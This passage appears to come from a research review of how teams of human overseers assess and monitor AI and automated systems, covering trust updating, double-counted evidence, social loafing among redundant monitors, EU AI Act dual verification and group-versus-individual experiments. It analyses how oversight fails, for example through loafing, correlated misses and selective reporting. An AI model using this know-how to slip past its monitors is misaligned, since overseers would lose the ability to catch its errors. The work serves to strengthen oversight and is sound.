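This equals r only if the person weighs success and failure equally. Someone who gives failure three times the weight of success will settle at 0.75 for a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and at 0.33 for one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A colleague who never works with the robot but keeps hearing this person's reports will settle at the same value, and more conversation wouldn't correct either of them.

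If both people work with the robot, the result depends on how much weight each gives to success and failure. Suppose they take alternate sessions with a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and report to each other after each one. One weighs success and failure equally, and the other gives failure three times as much weight. Without talking, their trust would settle at 0.90 and 0.75. If a success adds 1 and a report adds the gap between them to α or β, then under Guo, Yang and Shi's equations it would settle at about 0.84 and 0.76 instead. The accurate person has moved much further than the inaccurate one, and their average has fallen from 0.825 to 0.80, further from the truth. Someone with high trust has a small total of bad experience, so even a modest addition to it lowers their trust noticeably. Colleagues who talk therefore don't necessarily move towards whoever is right, at least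 in this model, which assumes that people report honestly and that the robot never changes.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two overseers have each watched an AI system do ten tasks, all of them different, and each has seen eight successes. If α and β simply count successes and failures, each overseer starts with α = 8 and β = 2. After comparing notes, each should have α = 16 and β = 4. The estimated success rate is still 80 per cent, but the standard deviation of the Beta distribution falls from about 12 percentage points to 9, so the estimate is more certain.

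In the trust model, communication changes nothing here because both people report 0.8 (apart from random variation in how people express their trust), so the gap between their reports is zero. Each person's totals stay at 8 successes and 2 failures, which affects how they respond to later evidence. If one of them then sees only four successes in ten new tasks, the estimate should fall to 20/30, or 67 per cent. The model leaves out the colleague's ten tasks, so its estimate falls to 12/20, or 60 per cent.

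In other experiments, people do become more certain when they agree. When Koriat's pairs had given the same answer about two lines, their confidence rose from 75 to 83 per cent after they talked. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* found that a pair's joint bet on an answer was best described as the sum of the amounts each person would bet, with opposing bets subtracted and the total capped at the largest bet allowed. Confidence in one answer is different from trust in a system, but these results suggest that the trust model leaves out something people do.

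An overseer is justified in becoming more certain only if the colleague's evidence is new. If both overseers had watched the *same* ten tasks, they would have seen only eight successes in ten between them, and treating this as 16 in 20 would count each task twice. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating related evidence as if it were independent.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives how much weight to give overlapping evidence. Its model combines a person's evidence with an AI's on a yes-or-no question, but the arithmetic is the same for two people. Each judge's evidence consists of clues, and λ is the share of one judge's clues that the other also has. If the judges are equally good, the right weight on each one's evidence is 1/(1 + λ).

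Suppose the doctor and the nurse each start with no opinion about a draft letter, read it, and become 75 per cent sure that it is right, which means odds of 3 to 1. If their clues are entirely separate, they should multiply their odds, which gives 9 to 1. If they share clues, they must first raise each one's odds to the power of the weight.

| Share of clues in common (λ) | Weight on each | Joint odds | Joint probability |
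|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

Two reviewers who have read the same notes and noticed the same things should be no more confident together than either was alone. If they ignore this overlap, they will say they are 90 per cent confident.

When the judges are equally good, this mistake makes them overconfident but doesn't change their answer, because both weights are too large by the same factor. When one judge is better than the other, it can also change the answer. Kong and colleagues show that a person who ignores a large overlap can become less accurate as the AI becomes more capable, because a more capable AI supplies more of the evidence that the person counts twice.

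Evidence can also be counted twice when people pass it on. Say the doctor tells the nurse that the tool is poor at urgent letters, and the nurse tells the administrator. When the administrator later mentions the problem to the doctor, it sounds like confirmation, although all three are relying on one letter that the doctor saw in March. The trust model doesn't correct for this. In the earlier example, a colleague's report of 0.85 raised the overseer's trust from 0.60 to 0.67. If the colleague repeats it the next day without having seen any more of the robot's work, trust rises again, to 0.70. The model also gives no weight to new evidence that agrees with what the overseer already believes.

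Overseers can avoid much of this by sharing what they have seen as well as what they think. A colleague who hears "I'd trust it about 80 per cent" can't tell whether the speaker has checked five letters or five hundred, or whether the two of them have checked the same ones. If the speaker instead says "Eight of the ten urgent letters from Tuesday were right", the colleague can add the new letters to their own count and leave out any that both have seen. Sharing counts also avoids the problem of people weighing failures more heavily than successes, since the counts are the same whoever reports them.

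### Discussion compared with voting

Team discussion should be compared with simple voting, which takes less effort and also combines several people's knowledge. One laboratory experiment made this comparison using social media posts, half of them true and half false. Stanford University students judged ten posts each, 124 of them working alone and the rest in 40 groups of three that discussed every post aloud until they agreed. The researchers also drew random trios from the students who had worked alone and combined their answers by computer.

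| Who judged the posts | False posts right | True posts right | All posts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 82.1% | 69.8% | 76.0% |
| Groups that discussed | 89.5% | 71.0% | 80.3% |
| Simulated trios, majority vote | 90.1% | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| Simulated trios, all three must be right | 57.1% | 34.4% | 45.7% |

The groups that talked were significantly better than individuals at spotting false posts, but not at recognising true ones. A simulated majority vote was 3.5 points more accurate overall than the groups, though the difference could be due to chance. The groups far outperformed simulated trios that needed all three members to be right, a comparison the researchers included because the real groups also had to agree unanimously. This is a very low standard, because three people judging independently, each right 76 per cent of the time, will all be right on only 44 per cent of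 posts, while a real group can persuade a mistaken member to change their answer.

So discussion helped these students mainly by combining three people's judgments, which a vote would have done without the conversation. Discussion might help more if each member knew something the others didn't. The students all read the same posts and had no special knowledge, whereas the clinic's reviewers each see a different part of the tool's work.

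Communication may make people's errors more alike. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) analysed the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events. Some worked in teams whose members could see each other's forecasts. After adjusting for question difficulty and forecaster skill, two members of the same team were both wrong 1.15 times as often as two forecasters from different teams (interval 1.11 to 1.20). Three members of the same team were all wrong 1.21 times as often as three forecasters from different teams (interval 1.11 to 1.41). The team analysis covered 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams.

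The project had randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training, and two people with the same training were both wrong no more often than two people with different training (a ratio of 1.00). Learning the same method evidently didn't make their errors more alike, but seeing their teammates' forecasts may have. The evidence that communication was the cause is weaker than an experiment would provide, because the project may not have assigned people to teams at random, and teammates who already thought alike would also have shared more errors.

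The increase is moderate too. If two forecasters from different teams are both wrong on 10 per cent of questions, two teammates would both be wrong on 11.5 per cent. Most of the shared error had nothing to do with teams. Beaumaster and Schrater found that any three forecasters in the project were all wrong 2.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent, largely because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Since the analysis allows for each forecaster's skill, we can't tell from it whether working in a team made people more accurate. Team members could have become more accurate while their remaining errors became more alike.

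The formula for averaging several judges' estimates shows how these two effects trade off. This example assumes no common bias and uses invented figures, since nobody seems to have measured either effect for overseers of AI systems. Without discussion, overseers' estimates of a system's success rate have a standard deviation of 12 points and a correlation of 0.3. Discussion lowers the standard deviation to 10 points, because everyone learns something, but raises the correlation to 0.6. The average of three people's estimates then has a typical error of 8.8 points without discussion and 8.6 with it. For a panel of 30, the typical error is 6.8 points without discussion and 7.8 with it. A small team loses little when its members' errors become more alike, because it has few independent errors to cancel, but a large panel loses most of the advantage of its size.

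## Shared goals, effort and divided responsibility

Comparisons between discussion and voting usually assume that overseers tell each other what they have seen and examine the system as carefully in a team as they would alone. Organisations often try to encourage both by giving the team a shared goal. This can mean a common reward, a common definition of success, or joint responsibility for the result. These have different effects, and one that makes people more honest can also make them work less.

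A common reward should encourage honesty. Suppose the clinic promises its three reviewers a bonus if their joint estimate of the referral tool's success rate comes close to the audited figure. A reviewer who misleads the other two makes the estimate worse and lowers her own expected bonus. But sharing the bonus also weakens her reason to work. Say an extra hour of checking would add £30 to the team's expected bonus, and she values the hour at £15. She would do the extra checking if she kept the whole £30, but her third is only £10, so she doesn't.

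If overseers define success in the same way, their honest reports can be compared. The doctor may count a letter as right only if it sets the correct urgency, while the administrator counts any letter that the hospital accepts without a query. They could read the same 100 letters and honestly report success rates of 70 and 95 per cent. Agreeing on a definition would remove this difference and lead everyone to check for the same faults, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to check harder.

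Joint responsibility means that all three reviewers answer for a bad letter. This gives each of them a reason to point out a colleague's mistake before the letter goes out, but also to help cover it up afterwards. The effect on effort depends on whether anyone can tell who missed what. If nobody can, each reviewer may leave the work to the others.

### Evidence that people keep to themselves

Psychologists study information sharing with hidden-profile tasks. All members of a group know some of the facts, each member also knows a few that the others don't, and the group can find the best answer only by combining what its members know. Capability judgements can easily take this form. Everyone at the clinic has seen the vendor's demonstration, but perhaps only the nurse knows that the tool confuses two departments, and only the doctor knows that it overlooked a lump.

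Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, asked 30 groups of three French psychology students to decide who had caused a road accident. All members received the same 19 facts, and each also received three private clues that pointed to a different innocent suspect: a father who had been drinking, an inexperienced driver or a speeding motorcyclist. Together, the nine clues pointed to the father's 17-year-old son. When 35 other people received all the information, 83 per cent chose him.

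Half of the groups had to reach a joint decision. In the other half, each member's goal was to outdo the others by being the first to offer the best solution. Neither kind of group could win a prize. Toma and Butera then repeated the experiment with 28 groups of students from various subjects.

| Result | Cooperating, first experiment | Competing, first experiment | Cooperating, second experiment | Competing, second experiment |
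|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private clues as a share of all items mentioned | 65% | 38% | 62% | 34% |
| Times a member ruled out someone's initial suspect | 4.2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Groups in which all three named the culprit | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Groups in which at least one did | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

Competing groups did not mention significantly fewer of the facts that everyone had, so they mainly held back the clues that could have helped their rivals. They also did much worse on the measure in the last row, which is the fairest comparison of their decisions because competing members had no reason to persuade the others of the right answer.

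Part of the difference may come from the race to answer first, though. In the first experiment, competing groups talked for an average of 131 seconds, because the discussion stopped when one member handed in an answer. Cooperating groups talked for 216 seconds. Toma and Butera point out that someone in the cooperating groups also announced a decision after about 131 seconds. But those groups then had almost a minute and a half to find a mistake.

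Toma and Butera conclude that competing groups decided badly more because they ruled out too few suspects than because they held back clues. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because groups that shared more clues also tended to rule out more suspects, and about 30 groups are too few to separate the two effects reliably. In the second experiment, members who mistrusted their partners shared less and ruled out fewer suspects. Mistrust may have caused this, but members may also have become suspicious because their partners said so little.

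A common reward doesn't guarantee that a group will use what its members know. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes a hidden-profile experiment in which the researchers gave members the same preferences and paid them for good choices, yet most groups chose the inferior option. Toma and Butera's cooperating groups may have done so well partly because their information sheets showed which clues were private. Overseers have no such sheets, but a team leader could get some of the same benefit by asking each person what they have seen that nobody else has.

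### A reviewer who gains from the rating

Toma and Butera's students wanted to be first and didn't care who was guilty, but an overseer may care what the answer is. The administrator who recommended buying the referral tool looks better if the tool is rated highly, while a nurse who expects to lose working hours to it benefits from a low rating. If people withhold clues just to be first, we would expect them to withhold information when their job or reputation is at stake, although nobody seems to have tested this with ratings of an AI system's capability.

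Both of them can skew the rating without lying about any letter, by choosing which ones to mention. Say each has checked 20 different letters and found 14 good and 6 bad, a rate of 70 per cent. The administrator mentions all 14 good letters but only 2 of the bad ones, so the rate looks like 88 per cent. The nurse mentions all 6 bad letters but only 6 of the good ones, so it looks like 50 per cent. Together they report 20 good letters out of 28, or 71 per cent, which is almost exactly right, but only by luck. If both wanted a high rating, they would report 28 out of 32, or 88 per cent, and adding a third reviewer with the same interest wouldn't bring the figure down.

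Sharing counts instead of opinions keeps a team from counting the same evidence twice, but reviewers can still choose which letters to count. The clinic could prevent this by drawing a random list of letters in advance and asking for a verdict on each one. It could also pay reviewers according to how close their estimates come to the result of an audit. A prize for the closest estimate would be riskier, because it would again give reviewers a reason to withhold evidence from each other.

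The experiment with two drones couldn't reveal such problems, because participants received a team bonus to promote cooperation and *TIP* assumes that people report their trust truthfully.

### Checking less because a colleague is checking too

People who report everything they see may still not look very hard. Social loafing means putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. In classic experiments, people pulled a rope less hard or clapped more quietly in a group than alone.

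In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether this also happens when people supervise a machine. Thirty-six participants, nearly all students, spent 48 minutes in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. They did two other tasks while an automatic system made 144 decisions, which they could check by opening two sets of raw data. Some worked alone. Others believed that a partner behind a screen was checking the same decisions, and that the researchers would judge only the team's result. The system never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not whether they would catch a fault.

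Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, compared with 85 for those with a partner. Together, the two partners in a pair fully checked an average of 125 different decisions. On these averages, two people who worked independently and as hard as those working alone would have reached about 137, so loafing removed roughly half of the pairs' possible gain. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing cancelled the gain entirely, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. The advantage did shrink over time, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less.

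In two further experiments, Cymek had people look for automation failures either alone or in one of two kinds of team. According to *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants who expected only their team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and their teams' combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance did about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did.

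Losing a quarter of each person's detections matters most when individuals are already good. If one person alone catches a share p of the failures, two independent partners who each lose a quarter catch

1 − (1 − 0.75p)²

The pair catches more than one partner would alone only if p, the share each would catch alone, is below about 0.89. Partners who would each have caught 80 per cent alone catch 84 per cent together, but those who would each have caught 95 per cent alone catch only 92 per cent together.

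Larger teams can make this worse. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. In that calculation, teams of two or three still beat one person, but larger ones eventually do worse. Suppose, for example, that one monitor catches 90 per cent of faults and each additional monitor lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two independent monitors then catch 93.8 per cent, three catch 93.6, four catch 90.8 and five catch 83.2.

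### When two monitors miss more than one

Loafing and shared error can each use up much of the benefit of a second monitor. If each of two monitors misses a fault with probability q, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

The first term is the chance that they both miss a fault if their misses are independent, and the second is the extra chance because they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose a monitor working alone misses 20 per cent of faults.

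| Arrangement | Each monitor misses | Correlation | Fault gets past everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 20% | – | 20% |
| Two, independent | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Two, with shared error | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Two, both relaxed | 35% | 0 | 12.3% |
| Two, both relaxed, with shared error | 35% | 0.5 | 23.6% |

A pair of monitors is still better than one if its members only put in less effort or only share errors, but worse if they do both. When each misses 35 per cent, the pair is worse than a single monitor if the correlation between their errors is above 0.34.

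The experiment with 144 decisions is a rough test of this example. People working alone left 22 per cent of decisions unchecked on average, while those with partners left 41 per cent, so they relaxed more than in the example. But only 13 per cent went unchecked by both partners, since they couldn't see each other's work and had little reason to skip the same decisions. Two people who check the same decision can still miss the same fault, because some faults are hard for anyone to see.

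### Whether the second checker sees the first one's verdict

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) found less loafing when people worked one after the other. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for 36 hidden letters E while ignoring similar letters F. In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. Second inspectors didn't see what the first had marked. Team members searched for as long as people working alone and covered as much of each image. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets. Teams found 71 per cent, somewhat more than the 64 per cent expected from two independent people who each find 40 per cent. Teams also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per team compared with 1.6 per person working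 alone.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks. They spent significantly less time on the images than the first inspectors, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Teams still found more targets than people working alone. In an earlier study that Cymek summarises, on quality control in a simulated chemical plant, second checkers also cut back substantially on checking when they could see the verdicts of a very reliable colleague, but not when the verdicts were hidden.

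The task may also explain why these inspectors loafed less than the control-room monitors. An inspector who finds fewer than half of the targets can easily believe that a second inspector is useful, whereas one diligent person can check an automatic system completely. The control-room monitors also had other tasks competing for their attention. Overseers of a capable AI system are probably more like the monitors, because they have a full workload and the system is usually right.

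People may leave work to robots as well as to colleagues. In *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, Pinker describes a later study by Cymek's group in which 44 volunteers inspected electronic components, some of them double-checking a robot's work. Pinker reports that people treat robots much as they treat human partners. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the researchers think loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know that someone is watching. They expect people to lose more motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback.

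### Making people answerable for their own checking

If people loaf because their individual effort is hidden in a team, making each person accountable should reduce loafing. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested accountability in airline-style simulations where pilots could make mistakes by following faulty automation or by overlooking a problem that it didn't report. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. In a later analysis of the results, pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

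That second finding doesn't show that a feeling of accountability improves checking, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The 2018 control-room experiments provide better evidence for accountability, because the researchers decided who would expect individual feedback. The two results may also be compatible, since individual feedback brought team members back to the level of people working alone, while the pilots may already have been working near their usual level, which would leave little for the instructions to restore.

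Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing instrument readings they had expected, even when those readings had not been there. An honest overseer may therefore report checks that never happened, so an organisation needs a record made at the time to know what its staff looked at.

Useful individual feedback requires cases with known answers. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, mainly because screeners overlook real threats when they are rare. The clinic could mix letters with known errors into each reviewer's pile. It would learn how often each reviewer misses an error and, if two reviewers receive the same letters, how often both miss the same error. Scoring reviewers against the known answers instead of ranking them against each other should also make them less likely to treat colleagues as rivals.

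### Two people for a biometric match

EU law requires a second checker in one narrow case. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, bars organisations using certain biometric systems from taking any "action or decision" based on an identification unless it "has been separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". These people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

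The systems concerned perform remote biometric identification. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the law defines these as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. An example is matching a face in security-camera footage with an indexed collection of pictures. The European Commission excludes facial recognition at a stadium gate if visitors have to step in front of the camera to get in.

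Like the rest of Article 14, this duty will not apply to such systems until 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the committee writing the technical standards more time to publish them.

The rule most directly addresses incompetence and the danger that one person approves a match without checking it properly. A false match leads to action only if both people accept it. As in the earlier table, if each would wrongly accept 20 per cent of false matches, together they accept 4 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but 23.6 per cent if they relax and share errors, which is worse than one careful person. The rule also blocks more true matches. If each person independently rejects 10 per cent of them, the pair blocks 19 per cent.

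How well the rule prevents loafing and shared error depends on what "separately" means in practice. Article 14(5) doesn't expressly forbid showing the second person the first one's verdict, and Cymek's second inspectors spent less time under that arrangement. Even if the verdicts stay hidden, both people know which match the system has proposed, and a lookalike may fool them both. Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the system's operator. Under the recital, automatic log entries for the two verifications could be sufficient. A log can identify who confirmed a match, but it doesn't show how long they spent checking unless it also records the time.

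Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Awareness is hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that two trained people approve every match. To find out whether they catch false matches, a tester would have to give them some and count how many they both accept.

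An organisation could use the same records to judge the system's capability. It would need to log both checkers' verdicts on every match, including those they rejected, and later establish which matches were right. It could then calculate how often the system proposes a false match and how often the two checkers make the same mistake. Article 14(5) doesn't require either figure.

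## Experiments that compare groups with individuals

A rule that requires two checkers is based on the assumption that two people catch more of a machine's mistakes than one. Few researchers have tested this by giving the same automated advice to some people working alone and to others working together. Those who have done so mostly counted errors or measured reliance, so their results are only indirect evidence about capability judgements.

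### Two-person crews with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes flight simulations in which students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced the map and gauge events and recommended a response. The students knew that the map and gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong.

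An omission error here means missing an event because the aid didn't announce it. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation even though the map or gauges contradict it. Skitka gave 48 people working alone and 48 two-person crews six chances to make each kind of error over four flights. In each crew, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems.

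On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Crews and individuals did not differ significantly on either type, and *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) describes them as equally likely to make each. The NASA report gives only combined averages, so it doesn't show whether either did slightly better.

An average of 1.85 errors in six means that people missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events. Two independent monitors would both miss an event only about 10 per cent of the time, or 0.6 times in six. Skitka's experiment was large enough to detect a drop from 1.85 errors to 0.6, but it could easily have failed to detect a smaller one, because the difference between crews and individuals had a standard error of nearly 0.4 errors. The result rules out most of the benefit people might expect from a second monitor, but it doesn't prove that the second monitor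 was useless.

The division of work probably explains part of this. The co-pilots had sums to do, and a co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to get the pilot to act on it. The co-pilots may also have left the monitoring to the pilots, as the control-room monitors did with their partners. The aid's announcements appeared on a screen that both crew members could see, so one wrong recommendation could mislead them both.

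Skitka also varied the training for both crews and individuals. Participants told that they *could* check the aid's recommendations against the map and gauges made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of a possible six. Those told that they *must* check made 3.31. Those taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them made 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. This short lesson reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the first group, while adding a second person had no detectable effect. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation didn't help either.

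No version of the training reduced omission errors, probably because people have to watch the gauges the whole time to catch an event that the aid fails to announce, whereas a wrong recommendation at least gives them a reason to look.

### What solo users thought of the same aid

In another experiment in the NASA report, Skitka asked people to estimate how reliable the aid was, which is a capability judgement in the strict sense. Eighty students flew alone, half of them with the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, and 94 per cent of its recommendations were right. On average, its users estimated these figures at 81 and 82 per cent. If they counted both kinds of failure together, the correct figure would be 88 per cent, so their estimates were still too low.

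This low opinion did not make them careful. They followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They also missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students who had no aid and so had to watch for themselves. (Across all 100 events, the aid's users still did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84.)

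It is less clear whether people who considered the aid less reliable made fewer errors. Skitka writes that those who considered it most reliable made the fewest errors. But her table seems to show that participants made fewer errors the more often they thought the aid had failed, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.44. The pattern in the table would make more sense, because people who expect failures have a reason to check the gauges.

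These estimates were 12 or 13 points off even when averaged over about 40 people. Skitka reports no such estimates from the crews, so it is unclear whether talking to a partner would have corrected the error or made both people more confident in it.

### Groups that followed a weak algorithm more often

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 small groups of online workers. They predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, using a short profile of each defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used for this purpose. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom until they all chose the same answer. Everyone earned 40 cents for each correct prediction.

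Each participant first practised alone on eight other cases and learned their outcomes. COMPAS was right on 62.5 per cent of the practice cases. The researchers then drew six cases for each individual or group from a pool of 30, on which COMPAS was right 56.7 per cent of the time.

| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Final answer matched COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
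| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

Groups followed COMPAS's predictions significantly more often than individuals did, both when the predictions were right and when they were wrong. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how often they made correct decisions. Neither was good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Individuals followed right predictions 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and groups followed them 8 points more often.

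Members of groups also understood COMPAS about as poorly as people who worked alone. Chiang and colleagues asked each person how strongly each item in the profile, such as age or number of previous crimes, influenced the program's predictions, then correlated the answers with the real influences. The average correlation was 0.10 for group members and 0.05 for individuals, where 1 would be perfect. Group members answered separately, and the question was only about how COMPAS worked. Chiang and colleagues did not measure how accurate people thought the program was, although the practice cases had given everyone some basis for an estimate.

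### Why COMPAS's accuracy matters so much

Whether following advice more often pays depends on how good the advice is. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right answer, so

accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w)

where a is the share of cases the AI gets right, r is the share of its right predictions that people follow, and w is the share of its wrong predictions that they follow. Groups had an r that was 0.13 higher than individuals' and a w that was 0.15 higher. They therefore gain 0.13 × a on the cases the AI gets right and lose 0.15 × (1 − a) on the others. The two cancel when a is about 0.54.

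COMPAS was right 56.7 per cent of the time, which is very close to the level at which groups and individuals would have been equally accurate. The experiment could therefore hardly have found a large difference in accuracy, whatever the merits of deciding in groups. If people had behaved in the same way with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, groups would have made 72 per cent of decisions correctly and individuals 61 per cent. With an AI that was right 30 per cent of the time, groups would have made 45 per cent correctly and individuals 52 per cent. These figures are not predictions, because people would presumably treat such different systems differently. They show that the same behaviour can make groups more or less accurate than individuals, depending on how often the AI is right.

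The task was also very hard. In a pilot study with the same 30 profiles, people without advice were right 47.5 per cent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Few group members are likely to have known anything that would have helped the others.

### The AI as tiebreaker

Chiang and colleagues read the chat logs to find out why groups followed COMPAS more. Many discussions opened with its prediction, and some members kept reminding the others of it. When members could not persuade one another, some groups used COMPAS to settle the disagreement. In one such discussion, a participant proposed to "just go with the machine".

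This habit alone could account for nearly all of the difference. The researchers planned groups of three, but dropouts left 49 trios and 43 pairs. Suppose each member is inclined to follow COMPAS as often as people working alone, independently of the others. Suppose also that trios go with the majority and that pairs follow COMPAS whenever they disagree. With this mix of trios and pairs, groups would follow 77 per cent of right predictions and 65 per cent of wrong ones. The measured figures were 76 and 68 per cent.

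The close match may be partly luck, because members weren't independent and some trios also used COMPAS as a tiebreaker. But it means groups could have followed the program more often without any member trusting it more. They had to agree on an answer, and COMPAS's prediction was the easiest one to agree on. If an organisation handled disagreement with another check instead of defaulting to the program's answer, its groups might not rely on the program any more than individuals do.

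Groups sometimes correctly overruled COMPAS. When they did, members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accepted the prediction when members held weak and conflicting opinions, and rejected it when somebody felt strongly that it was wrong.

Groups' accuracy also varied less with the defendant's race. Individuals were 14 points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Groups and individuals didn't differ significantly on the other fairness measures.

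### What diversity changed

A team whose members think differently might rely less on the AI. To examine this, Chiang and colleagues used predictions that participants had made a few days earlier, without AI, about defendants who differed mainly in race and in how serious the charge was. They calculated how much each factor influenced each participant, and called a group highly diverse only if every pair of members leaned in opposite directions on at least one factor.

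The 13 highly diverse groups followed COMPAS in 60 per cent of cases, the same rate as individuals, while the other 79 groups followed it in 75 per cent. The diverse groups were not reliably more accurate. They also tended to rate a Black defendant as much less likely to reoffend than an otherwise identical defendant of another race, which the other groups didn't do.

Thirteen groups is a very small sample, and Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison. Group size may also have affected the result, since a pair needs only one disagreement to count as diverse and a trio needs three. If the effect is real, it still fits the arithmetic above, because following an AI so close to the break-even point less often should change accuracy very little.

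### Appointing a critic

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that tried to make groups more discerning by adding a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the prevailing view to test it. A chatbot built on GPT-3.5 played this role. It argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's majority, and it either posed questions at the start or took part throughout.

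The prediction task was the same, but members now wrote down their own predictions before seeing the AI's, and a majority vote settled each case. The researchers used a new AI model and deliberately made its accuracy uneven by removing Black defendants with few previous crimes from its training data. It was right on 66 per cent of test cases overall but only 48 per cent of cases involving such defendants. A team that judged the AI's capability well would have followed it less on those cases.

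The chatbot that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly increased appropriate reliance, though mainly on the kinds of case the AI had been trained on. The version that only asked opening questions about the AI's prediction slightly reduced under-reliance, mainly on kinds of case the AI hadn't been trained on. The version that argued against the majority had no significant effect. This suggests that groups needed a reason to examine the AI's answer, and that general encouragement to disagree wasn't enough.

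People who argued with the interactive critic of the AI made the best decisions, yet they rated their own performance and teamwork the lowest. An organisation that chose its review procedure by asking staff how well each one worked might therefore reject the best one. All participants worked in groups, so we can't tell whether the critic would have helped individuals just as much.

### Advice before or after discussion

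In the first COMPAS experiment, people saw the prediction before they had formed an opinion. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues had Italian master's students answer alone first. The students solved 19 logic puzzles with help from an apparent chatbot whose answers the researchers had scripted. Of the chatbot's 19 answers, 13 (68.4 per cent) were right.

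Everyone had a minute to answer each puzzle alone. What came next depended on the arrangement:

- 22 individuals saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to give a final one.
- "Group-first" teams of four discussed the puzzle for a minute and gave a joint answer, then saw the AI's answer and had another minute.
- "AI-first" teams of four saw the AI's answer straight away and then had two minutes to discuss it.

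In their final answers, individuals with the AI got 69.1 per cent of the puzzles right, group-first teams 75 per cent and AI-first teams 79 per cent. Teams were also significantly less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which is the opposite of what the COMPAS experiment would suggest.

There were very few teams, however. Natali and colleagues report six, but their error counts and statistical tests fit seven, four of them group-first. If there were seven, they would have solved 77 per cent of the puzzles overall, about 8 points more than individuals. A single team that solved five more puzzles than the others would account for half of that gap. Neither kind of team beat the AI's own score by a statistically significant margin.

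The effect of the order of advice and discussion is even harder to judge. The 4-point difference between AI-first and group-first teams comes to less than one puzzle per team. AI-first teams also had twice as long to consider the advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that group-first teams became attached to the answer they had already agreed on. That is possible, but those teams may instead have run out of time.

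In Natali and colleagues' group-first teams, the AI's advice seems to have improved performance more than discussion did, although the researchers conclude that discussion with other people is the most powerful aid. Combining the members' separate answers, weighted by confidence, would have produced 38 errors. Discussion reduced this to 32, but the resulting accuracy of 58 per cent was still well below what individuals achieved with the AI. The AI's advice, with a further minute of discussion, then cut the errors to 19.

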